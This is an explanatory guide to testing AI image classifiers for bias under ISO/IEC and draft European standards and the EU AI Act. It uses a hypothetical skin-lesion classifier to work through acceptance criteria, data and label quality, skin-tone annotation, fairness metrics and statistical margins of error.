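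The choice of groups can also hide a problem. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for Europe's national equality bodies, warns that providers decide which groups to compare and can define them in ways that make a system look fairer. When a group is too broad, its average hides failures within it, as happened to darker-skinned women in the Face++ results. When a group is very small, a large gap can look like chance. Developers who fix the list of groups before they see any results have less room to choose groups that make their system look good.

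### From "skin images taken in clinics" to a testable domain

TS 12791 requires a record of the intended operating conditions, which can include the place of use, the training of operators and the population. The level of detail depends on the organisation's role. A company selling a general pre-trained model should anticipate many settings, while a clinic putting a system into use should describe its own more precisely. The 24029-3 draft requires a description of the intended domain by its relevant attributes, each with limits or a set of categories. "Skin images taken in clinics" might become:

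| Attribute | Values inside the intended domain | Number of values | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Fitzpatrick types I to VI | 6 | None |
| Age | 18–39, 40–59, 60–79, 80 and over | 4 | Children |
| Camera | Three named clinic cameras | 3 | Patients' phones |
| Lighting | Flash, room light, daylight | 3 | Dim rooms |
| Body site | Head, trunk, arms, legs, hands and feet | 5 | Inside the mouth |

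These five attributes give 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,080 combinations. If the 10,000 test images were spread evenly, each combination would have about nine images and, on average, less than one cancer. Adding sex as a sixth attribute would double the combinations to 2,160.

Testing two attributes at a time is more manageable because the table contains only 173 pairs of values, but some pairs would have little data. Dividing the test's 200 cancers on darker skin among three skin types and five body sites leaves about 13 for each pair. The makers will have to choose which combinations to test properly, and perhaps collect more images for them.

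The domain also needs a list of perturbations. The draft recommends describing the type of each one, how it varies and how intense it is, with a justification. "Blur" alone is too vague to test, so the makers could measure the blur in a sample of clinic photographs and choose the level that only one in twenty exceeds. Another team could reproduce that test, and a clinic with worse cameras could see that the result does not cover its own pictures.

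ISO/IEC also allows developers to adjust the domain during design as they learn more about the system. This is sensible if a clinic reports a problem that nobody foresaw. But a company could also remove the darkest skin types from the domain after a poor result, and the model would pass without having improved. A dated record of each change and the reason for it would at least let a buyer see what had happened.

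### What to ask suppliers, and what to do with the answers

Many developers buy their images, their labels or a pre-trained network. TS 12791 requires suppliers of AI systems or components to disclose what could affect bias, such as the choice of algorithm or unrepresentative sampling. Data suppliers must disclose where the data came from, how they labelled it and the results of quality checks, including how often labellers agreed. They should also describe where the labellers worked, their working conditions and, in aggregate, who they were. The makers of the lesion classifier would especially want to know how much experience the labellers had with dark skin.

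These duties are subject to legal requirements, though a supplier that withholds information must disclose how much and justify withholding it. A larger limitation is that the specification binds only suppliers that claim to conform to it, so the buyer has to rely mainly on the contract. ISO/IEC recommends that agreements with third parties include measures against unwanted bias, particularly where the buyer cannot get full technical information.

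The organisation must then document, assess and treat the bias risks it has identified. For the lesion classifier, one entry might be: "Most training images show lighter skin, so the model may miss more cancers on darker skin, and clinics that discharge the patients it clears would delay their treatment." With an entry this specific, testers know which group to examine and which error to count, and can choose more easily among the 1,080 combinations. *Algorithmic bias risk management methodology* (2025), on the website of Estonia's equality commissioner, includes a spreadsheet workbook for this kind of analysis, which organisations can use alongside their existing risk-management standard.

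### Fixing the pass marks

TS 12791 calls pass marks acceptance criteria. The organisation must set them before it evaluates the system, justify them in writing and make them testable. Criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum false negative rate (the share of cancers missed). Suppose the makers of the lesion classifier had agreed on four:

| Acceptance criterion | Result | Verdict |
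|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity of at least 85% | 87% | Pass |
| Sensitivity of at least 80% in each group | 90% lighter skin, 75% darker skin | Fail |
| Gap between groups of at most 5 points | 15 points | Fail |
| Fall in sensitivity of at most 7 points under the agreed blur | Not yet tested | Open |

If the first criterion had been the only one, the makers could have released the model. To pass the second, it would have to find 160 of the 200 cancers on darker skin, ten more than it does now. To pass the third without finding fewer cancers on lighter skin, it would have to find 170 of the 200.

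Whether the model meets the overall criterion also depends on who the patients are. It passes only where patients with darker skin have at most a third of the cancers, so it would fail at the clinic where half the patients have darker skin. An overall pass mark is therefore meaningful only with a description of the expected patients.

The gap criterion needs the minimum sensitivity for each group alongside it, because a model with 60% sensitivity in both groups has no gap. A model that flagged every lesion as malignant would pass all four criteria, because it would miss no malignant lesions. A complete set would also limit false alarms, perhaps starting from the model's current specificity of 90%.

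The makers also have to decide how to allow for chance. With 200 cancers in the test, a model whose true sensitivity on darker skin was exactly at the 80% pass mark would score below it almost half the time. If they decide only after a narrow failure, they will be tempted to excuse it.

The two documents differ on timing. The 24029-3 draft calls for thresholds at the start, but developers who have not set them by then can do so during design, after measuring baseline performance. Waiting for the baseline can prevent an unrealistic target, but it also lets a team that has seen performance fall by 8 points choose a limit of 9, which the classifier already meets. Using different images for the baseline and the final test would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the same weakness will probably show up in both.

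### The missing numbers

The main criticism of these documents is that they require thresholds without supplying any. ISO/IEC TS 12791 calls for "appropriate tolerances". In the 24029-3 draft, the limits on performance drops, failed tests and the probability of a failure depend on the task, the use, the context and existing good practice. For two more technical methods, the draft sets no pass mark and recommends using them only to compare models.

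A second company could require at least 70% in each group and a gap of no more than 20 points, and the same lesion classifier would pass. If the company had justified those figures in advance, it could meet the same clause as the makers whose model failed. Mittelstadt expects the choice of thresholds to fall to providers by default, and advises equality bodies to check for "ethics washing", where a company presents a system as fair by standards it chose itself.

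TS 12791 puts some limits on this freedom. Where performance differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied with how the system works. But the organisation chooses who takes part, and the clause does not specify what happens if they are dissatisfied.

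The usual reply is that acceptable error depends on use, and the example supports this. At the clinic where half the patients have darker skin, a dermatologist who examines everyone and catches 80% of the cancers the model misses leaves 5% of the cancers on darker skin undetected. If the clinic instead sends home everyone the model clears, the model would need 95% sensitivity on darker skin to match that. A single required sensitivity for both uses would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second, and it would be irrelevant to a classifier that inspects welds.

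Discrimination law does not provide a ready-made threshold either. Mittelstadt notes that European courts have described unlawful disparities with phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and considers these difficult if not impossible to turn into fixed numbers.

This reply is convincing against a universal threshold, but much weaker against thresholds for particular uses. A standard for triaging skin lesions could set a minimum sensitivity for each group and specify whether a doctor reviews the cases the model clears. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 ISO and IEC members were voting on whether to start TS 26312, on bias in AI used by healthcare organisations. Its proposed scope covers buying, introducing and monitoring systems, which is closer to clinical practice than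 a general document on classification, but still far broader than a single use.

### Who should choose them

Although the right threshold varies, the provider isn't necessarily the right party to choose it. According to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), the European standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the moral questions themselves. But if they seek agreement among groups with opposing interests, they may never reach it, because experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. The resulting standards could be too vague to help or too prescriptive to fit the variety of systems.

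Mittelstadt points out that manufacturers play a central role in standards bodies, while civil society groups often lack the money and staff to take part fully. Numbers set by such a committee would be more consistent than each company's own, but they could still favour industry. A civil society organisation has complained about the openness of the standard-setting process, and in September 2025 the EU's Ombudswoman began investigating how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

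Mittelstadt's guide advises equality bodies to judge each case themselves rather than wait for a standard to decide it. It describes a right under the AI Act for designated bodies to see a provider's documentation and, if that is not enough, to request further testing through the national market surveillance authority. It also advises equality bodies to insist on evidence about many groups, including intersecting ones, and on several measures of performance. They would usually check the provider's choice after the provider has made it. Written acceptance criteria would make that check much easier, since an investigator could ask why a company accepted a 20-point gap and who agreed to it.

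### Whether prEN 18283 will change this

Little public information suggests that the planned European standard on bias will set numerical limits. The scope in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) covers assessing and treating bias but doesn't mention acceptable levels. Its wording leaves much of the choice about unwanted bias to providers and deployers. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the committee was still adjusting the text and that ongoing projects were confidential.

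The companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope in CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The same committee is unlikely to set acceptable levels of bias in prEN 18283, although that draft could still standardise which groups and measures a provider must report.

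Critics who want more than that may have to get the draft rejected at the enquiry vote, since comments on an approved draft can be left until the next edition. A rejected draft gets more attention. For example, the quality-management draft, prEN 18286, didn't win enough support at an enquiry that closed in January 2026. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in March to consider requests to reopen its proposed responses. By July, Portail Qualité listed the standard as published.

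## Check the images and labels

Once developers have fixed the pass marks, they can look for problems in the data before they run the model. This is static testing, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 requires it. The organisation must measure the quality of its data separately for each at-risk group, and must justify in writing which measures it chose. It chooses the measures itself, but they have to reveal whether:

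- feature values, labels or other categories are out of balance
- the data resemble what the system will meet in use
- the data are diverse enough, both within each group and across groups
- missing or corrupted content falls evenly on the groups
- the format and the amount of information are consistent.

Suppose the makers of the lesion classifier trained it on 50,000 images and found this:

| Check | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
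|---|---|---|
| Images | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Images of malignant lesions | 4,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| Patients in the malignant images | 3,200 | 125 |
| Images too blurred or glaring to use | 800 (2%) | 800 (8%) |
| Typical image width | 1,000 pixels | 600 pixels |

Most people would check the first row, but it may be the least worrying. Darker skin makes up 20% of the images but only 11% of the cancers. Because cancer is half as common in the darker-skin images, the network could use skin tone as a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks did with the hospital. The 500 malignant images also come from only 125 people, about four images each, so they show far fewer than 500 different cancers. Deleting the unusable images would remove 800 from each group, but that is four times as large a share of the smaller group's data.

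These checks find only what the evaluator knows to count, a limit that ISO/IEC acknowledges. A team that didn't know a classifier can use surgical ink as a shortcut would have no reason to count inked moles.

### Balanced or representative

ISO/IEC defines representativeness as how closely a dataset approximates the statistical properties of the target population. Balance means having similar numbers in each group, and the two can conflict. If 20% of a clinic's patients have darker skin, a representative test set of 10,000 images would include about 2,000 of darker skin, while a balanced one would include about 5,000.

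Developers can test on a balanced set and still estimate overall sensitivity at the clinic. The balanced set gives a more precise figure for darker skin because it contains 500 cancers in that group instead of 200. To estimate overall sensitivity, developers weight the two groups' results by the clinic's mix: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%, the same as before. This works only if they know the mix and the images within each group resemble that clinic's patients.

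TS 12791 requires test data to be representative. It requires the same of training data unless the algorithm is specifically designed to learn from unrepresentative data. It suggests evening out the categories as a treatment for unwanted bias. Article 10(3) of the AI Act, which Davenport quotes in his slides, lets providers meet its data requirements with a combination of datasets, even if no single dataset meets them.

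Combining datasets can create shortcuts, as it did for the COVID-19 classifiers, and TS 12791 requires organisations to check whether combining them adds new risks of bias. If the makers of the lesion classifier bought 2,000 pictures of cancers on darker skin from one hospital, the balance of skin tones would improve, but the network could learn to recognise that hospital's camera.

Image counts are also a poor measure of diversity within a group. Melanomas in people with darker skin occur more often on the palms, on the soles and under the nails than those in people with lighter skin. A network trained on many images of darker-skinned arms and backs could still learn almost nothing about these cancers. Convenience samples, which ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines as data chosen because they are easy to obtain, are especially likely to have such gaps.

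### What ISO/IEC 5259 and prEN 18284 add

TS 12791 refers readers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series for the measures and the process of applying them. ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the final draft of Part 2, treats balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity as separate characteristics, alongside older ones such as completeness and consistency. An organisation selects the characteristics that matter for its use, attaches measures to them and sets requirements with its own acceptance criteria, as it does for performance. The makers of the lesion classifier might require malignant images from at least 1,000 different patients in each skin-tone group, which their training set would fall far short of.

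The draft European standard on datasets, prEN 18284, will define metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Davenport's outline from June 2025 covers raw data and annotations separately, with clauses for each on debiasing and on "poisoned" (deliberately corrupted) data. It also includes the "semantic independence" of test data. This presumably means that test images should differ from training images in content, so two photographs of the same mole would not count as independent.

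ETUC reported that the committee aimed to send the draft to the European Commission by 15 June 2026, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already names both the draft and Parts 1 to 5 of the ISO/IEC series as technical references in its *Data and data governance guideline*. But following them gives no presumption of conformity with Article 10. The first standard to gain that status under the AI Act covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

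### Whether the labels are right

ISO/IEC warns against assuming that manual annotations are high quality. It recommends clear instructions, spot checks, test items with known answers and a way to resolve disagreements. It also recommends having several people label the same data and measuring how often they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Two doctors who each called 95% of moles benign at random would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

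kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two dermatologists label 1,000 lesions on lighter skin and 1,000 on darker skin, and their disagreements split evenly in both directions:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Both label malignant | 90 | 50 |
| Both label benign | 880 | 890 |
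| They disagree | 30 | 60 |
| Observed agreement | 97% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 81.2% | 85.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.59 |

On darker skin, each doctor labels 80 of the 1,000 lesions malignant. By chance they would both choose malignant 0.08 × 0.08 of the time and both choose benign 0.92 × 0.92 of the time, which adds up to 85.3%. Kappa is therefore (94 − 85.3) / (100 − 85.3), or 0.59.

The doctors agreed on 97% of lesions on lighter skin and 94% on darker skin, but the gap was much wider among lesions that at least one of them suspected were cancer. They agreed on 90 of 120 such lesions on lighter skin (75%) and only 50 of 110 on darker skin (45%). A network trained on one doctor's labels would learn from much less reliable examples of cancer on darker skin, and a single kappa for all 2,000 lesions would not show this.

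Two doctors can agree on a wrong label, because both may have learned from the same textbooks, with few pictures of dark skin. A biopsy is better evidence, but doctors only biopsy moles they already find suspicious, so cancers they tend to overlook on darker skin will be missing from the biopsy-confirmed data. The labels in the chest X-ray studies may have had the same problem. TS 12791 asks organisations to consider the effects of labels that stand in for something nobody can observe directly, but measuring agreement will not reveal an error that all the labels share.

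### Finding out who is in the picture

All these comparisons require developers to know which group each image belongs to, and image collections rarely record it. If the training data lack a group identifier, TS 12791 requires the organisation to add one as metadata when the group is identifiable from the available data. Its example is a credit-rating system trained without gender, whose makers keep gender in a separate field for testing. The condition is harder to interpret for images, because networks can predict race from X-rays in which radiologists see no sign of it, and the clause does not specify whether that makes the group "identifiable".

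Developers can label demographic traits and skin tone by asking the people in the pictures, asking annotators to judge, or using software. Self-report is the best source for race, ethnicity or gender, because these concern identity and strangers can easily guess wrong. But it is often impossible for old images, and some people will decline to answer. Annotators can label skin tone afterwards, because it is at least partly visible and a classifier responds to the tone in the photograph, however the patient identifies. The camera and lighting do affect how it looks, though.

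The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the usual skin tone scale in 1975 to judge how much ultraviolet light patients could tolerate, based on how easily they said they burned and tanned. A photograph doesn't show how easily someone burns or tans, so annotators who assign one of the scale's six types from a picture are judging by colour instead. The Monk Skin Tone Scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades meant to be matched by eye. It separates darker tones more finely, but this leaves fewer examples of each. If darker skin covers five Monk shades, the 200 cancers in the lesion test average 40 per shade, compared with about 67 for each of three Fitzpatrick types.

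People can apply both scales with reasonable consistency. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets*, had three dermatologists and two groups of online workers assign Fitzpatrick types to 460 images of skin conditions. The online workers agreed with the dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with each other. For the Monk scale, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) used 1,515 images of 19 people in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. Annotators could match an expert's labels even in difficult lighting, but those from different parts of the world differed systematically. A company that hires all its annotators in one country could get high agreement and still have labels that are shifted towards one end of the scale. (With ordered scales like these, a weighted kappa is more suitable, because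 it penalises a one-step disagreement less than a five-step one.)

Software did worse. Groh and colleagues also tested the individual typology angle, which is calculated from the lightness *L* and yellowness *b* of the skin's pixels:

angle = arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*)

Its results matched the dermatologists' labels significantly less well than the dermatologists matched each other. One reason is that the angle given by the formula depends on how bright the photograph is. Skin with *L* = 60 and *b* = 20 has an angle of 27°, which counts as "tan". If a dimmer photograph lowers *L* to 50, the angle falls to 0° and the same skin counts as "brown".

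Mistakes in group labels usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose software sorts the 1,000 cancers in the lesion test and labels 40 of the 200 on darker skin as lighter, and 40 of the 800 on lighter skin as darker. The group sizes are still correct. If these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors, measured sensitivity is 78% on darker skin and 89.25% on lighter skin, so a 15-point gap is measured as 11.25 points.

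The mistakes may well be related, though. Perhaps the 40 mislabelled darker-skin pictures are the washed-out ones, and the classifier finds only half of the cancers in them. Measured sensitivity is then 83% on darker skin and 88% on lighter skin. The classifier would appear to meet both the 80% minimum and the 5-point limit on the gap, while actually failing both. Developers who use software to assign groups should therefore have people check a sample that includes both poor and good photographs.

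### What EU law allows

Privacy law can make it difficult to record the groups. EU law gives special protection to data on health and ethnic origin but not to data on age and sex. But a picture of a patient's lesion is health data, whatever else the developer records. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the resulting conflict between data protection law and non-discrimination law.

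Article 4a of the AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The amendment that put it there has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, processing under this exception must be "strictly necessary" and is allowed only when other data would not work.

When the permission was in Article 10(5), its conditions also limited re-use and required strong security such as pseudonymisation, controlled and documented access, and a written explanation of why the processing was necessary. Other parties could not receive or access the data. Read literally, that last condition would prevent an outside auditor from using the skin-tone labels to repeat the company's comparison, even though TS 12791 suggests independent audits.

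Companies have little guidance on what "strictly necessary" means. In 2025 Davenport said his working group was not standardising the provision, partly because it is a conditional permission rather than a requirement and partly because the committee lacked the expertise. He asked how anyone would standardise such phrases. For the lesion classifier, the case for necessity seems fairly strong, because synthetic pictures of dark skin cannot show how many real patients' cancers the model misses. But if the makers can label skin tone on closely cropped pictures that nobody can trace to a patient, anonymised data might be enough, and they would not need the exception.

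Extending the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk was controversial. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting it to cases where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*. Civil society groups objected that the extension would increase the collection of sensitive data. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that legislators nonetheless agreed that reducing bias is a public interest comparable to protecting personal data. Both concerns are reasonable. Nobody can measure the gap without group labels, but a file of patients' ethnic origins can harm those patients if it leaks or someone uses it for another purpose.

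### Whether better data gives fairer results

Chest X-rays provide some of the clearest evidence that the composition of training data matters. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of network on two large American collections. They varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% and measured AUC separately for women and men. Networks did worse on whichever sex was under-represented. Even with a 25% to 75% split, average performance on the minority sex was significantly lower than with an even split.

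Because the researchers changed the mix themselves, the result is better evidence of cause than a comparison of existing products would be. But it covers only sex, which is easy to record and splits patients into two large groups. AUC also measures only how well a network ranks patients within each group. A single decision threshold can miss far more disease in one group than in another with the same AUC, so balancing the images might not have removed the gaps in underdiagnosis that other researchers found.

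Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) got a less encouraging result in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained a model on everyday photographs of people, objects and activities, selected so that each label appeared equally often with men and with women. They then trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the labels alone, first using the true labels and then using the first model's predictions. Gender was easier to guess from the predictions than from the true labels. Models trained on balanced data amplified the link between labels and gender as much as models trained on the original data.

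"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough" explains that people can balance a dataset only for what they have labelled. A dataset may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in kitchen scenes and nobody has labelled them, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the dataset, the model will predict cooking too often for women.

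The two studies are compatible because Larrazabal and colleagues measured how accurately networks diagnosed each sex, while Wang and colleagues measured how far predictions depended on gender. For the lesion classifier, more images of cancers on darker skin would probably raise sensitivity for that group, but matching the numbers across groups would not stop the network from relying on a camera or ruler that happens to be associated with one of them. Resampling the existing images or adding synthetic ones can also change the numbers, but neither adds new patients.

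### Collecting images with consent

Most large image collections came from the web, usually without the consent of the people in them. Sony AI built an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the dataset also records details such as hairstyle, lighting and camera settings.

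Those details helped the researchers find gaps in accuracy and investigate their causes. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced part of this to greater variety in hairstyles. A dataset that recorded only gender would have revealed the gap but not the link to hairstyles. Models that answer questions about pictures also produced stereotypes. When researchers asked about a person's occupation, some answers described people from certain groups as criminals or sex workers, although nothing in the pictures suggested it.

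FHIBE is meant for testing and has about a hundredth as many images as ImageNet's training set. Consent is hard to combine with training at scale because someone has to recruit, inform and pay every participant, and check the pictures and annotations. Participants can also withdraw, so the dataset can change after publication and developers must record which version they tested with.

FHIBE would not directly help the makers of the lesion classifier because it contains no diagnosed lesions. If 10% of the lesions they photograph are malignant, they would need to photograph about 2,000 more lesions on darker skin, each with consent and a reliable diagnosis, to add 200 cancers. That would double the number of cancers on darker skin in their test but narrow the margin of error on sensitivity by only about 30%.

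## Measure performance group by group

After checking the images and labels, the makers of the lesion classifier can run it on their 10,000 test images and compare its answers with the true diagnoses. This is dynamic testing, and it starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): cancers flagged | 720 | 150 |
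| False negatives (FN): cancers missed | 80 | 50 |
| False positives (FP): benign lesions flagged | 720 | 180 |
| True negatives (TN): benign lesions cleared | 6,480 | 1,620 |

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), also known as TS 4213, defines the usual measures as ratios of these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
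| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 90% | 88.5% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | 45.5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Precision is the chance that a flagged lesion is malignant. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and it ignores the benign lesions that the model correctly clears. The gap between the groups is 15 points in sensitivity, 4.5 in precision and 1.5 in accuracy, so a company that reports only one measure can make the same weakness look serious or trivial.

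To keep these figures from being inflated, TS 4213 forbids any overlap between training and test images, and any use of the test set to tune the model. Its example is a model meant to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers. The model could recognise individual voices instead, so nobody's recordings should be in both sets. Similarly, when patients have several images each, all of a patient's images should be kept in one set rather than split at random, which would put many patients in both.

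### Uneven classes

A model that labelled every lesion benign would be 90% accurate on this test and find no cancers. CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18281, requires users to apply macro-averaging, balanced accuracy, weighted variants or another established remedy when classes are uneven and the metric is sensitive to that. The draft went to CEN members for enquiry in March 2026.

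Macro-averaging means calculating a measure for each class and taking the plain average. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model that clears everything gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, no better than a coin toss. The makers' model gets 90% on lighter skin and 82.5% on darker skin.

The phrase "weighted variants" may be a loophole, because weighting each class's recall by its number of images gives ordinary accuracy again. For darker skin, the result is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 90% = 88.5%.

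Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to each class but not to each group. For the whole test it is 88.5%, the average of 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a buyer could not tell from this figure that the model does worse on darker skin. Developers have to calculate it separately for each group.

The draft also requires software to guard against undefined results, such as division by zero. This matters for small groups because many of the 1,080 combinations in the intended domain would contain no cancers, which makes sensitivity 0/0. A program that prints this as 0% or 100% would falsely alarm or reassure readers.

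For the basic measures, prEN 18281 refers to the next edition of the ISO/IEC document, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), whose draft ISO registered on 29 May 2026. The clause numbers that prEN 18281 cites for accuracy, precision, recall and F1 match those in the 2022 edition, so these definitions will probably carry over.

### Fairness criteria

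A fairness criterion specifies which rate should be equal across groups. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a report on bias, covers four criteria. The table gives their usual definitions, along with that of predictive parity, which people often confuse with predictive equality. *P* means probability.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | *P*(flagged) | 18% | 16.5% | Nearly |
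| Equality of opportunity | *P*(flagged, given malignant) | 90% | 75% | No |
| Predictive equality | *P*(flagged, given benign) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Both of the previous two | 90% and 10% | 75% and 10% | No |
| Predictive parity | *P*(malignant, given flagged) | 50% | 45.5% | No |

Demographic parity nearly holds because few lesions are malignant. A group's share of flagged lesions is

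*P*(flagged) = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

where *p* is the share that are malignant, also called the base rate. With *p* at 10% in both groups, a 15-point gap in sensitivity changes the share flagged by only 1.5 points. An auditor who checked only demographic parity could approve a model that misses a quarter of the cancers on darker skin.

Demographic parity is also hard to justify for diagnosis, because it can reject a good model. If cancer were twice as common in one group, a classifier that made no mistakes would flag twice as many lesions there and fail the criterion. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes demographic parity as well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting who will commit another crime.

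Equality of opportunity fits the lesion classifier better because it compares patients with cancer, who have the most to lose. But it doesn't limit false alarms, and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes it as less stringent than equalized odds. A model with 90% sensitivity in both groups could flag 10% of benign lesions on lighter skin and 40% on darker skin and still satisfy equality of opportunity, but it would fail equalized odds.

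Meeting all these equalities doesn't make a model good. A classifier that labels everyone negative has rates of zero in both groups, so it satisfies all four criteria in TR 24027. ISO/IEC similarly notes that rejecting every job applicant is unbiased, but that qualified applicants would consider it unfair. The report deliberately doesn't define fairness, because views of it vary across cultures and generations. It advises organisations to be open about whose priorities they are following when they choose a measure.

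### Why some criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

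Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that the second made some imbalance in errors unavoidable. The confusion matrix implies that

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. When this rate, *p*, differs between groups but precision is the same, the false positive rate and sensitivity cannot both be equal across the groups.

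The same would happen at a clinic where 10% of the lesions on lighter skin are malignant but only 5% of those on darker skin. If the makers improved the model to 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, it would meet equalized odds, but its precision would be 50% on lighter skin and 32% on darker skin. To raise precision on darker skin to 50% without missing more cancers, they would have to cut the false positive rate there from 10% to 4.7%, and the two groups' rates would no longer match. Keeping the rate at 10% would require a sensitivity of 190%, which is impossible.

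Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- calibration: in each group, 30% of the lesions with a score of 0.3 are malignant, and likewise for every other score
- malignant lesions have the same average score in both groups
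- benign lesions have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Let *y* be the average score of malignant lesions and *x* that of benign ones. In a calibrated group, the average score of all lesions equals the base rate:

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

which rearranges to (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*). With a base rate of 10%, this gives 9*x* = 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 5%, it gives 19*x* = 1 − *y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations are true only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every benign lesion scores 0 and every malignant one scores 1. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that they can nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

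Neither of these theorems prevents the makers from closing the 15-point gap, because in their own test 10% of lesions are malignant in each group. If sensitivity on darker skin rose to 90%, the model would meet every criterion in the table. Even where base rates differ, developers can equalize both sensitivity and false positive rates if they accept unequal precision, so companies are wrong to cite the theorems as an excuse for unequal sensitivity. Accepting unequal precision seems right for the lesion classifier, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

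Part of the conflict may also come from the labels, since the recorded 5% is too low if doctors overlook cancers on darker skin.

### How precise a group's figure is

A sensitivity of 75% on 200 cancers is an estimate, and another 200 patients would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* cancers is

1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity | Margin | 95% interval |
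|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 800 | 90% | 2 points | 88% to 92% |
| Darker skin | 200 | 75% | 6 points | 69% to 81% |
| Women over 60 with darker skin | 40 | 75% | 13 points | 62% to 88% |

Here *n* is the number of cancers, not images. If a company advertises a test on 2,000 images of darker skin, but 1,800 of them show benign lesions, only the other 200 can be used to measure how often the classifier misses cancer.

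The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it clearly exceeds the makers' 5-point limit. It is less certain whether the 80% minimum is met, because 80% lies just inside the interval. For the 40 older women, the true figure could be very poor or nearly as good as on lighter skin.

Even these intervals are too narrow if some patients contributed several images, since a model that misses a cancer in one image will often miss it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of images per patient and *r* is the correlation between the model's errors on the same patient. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 images give only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6 points to more than 9.

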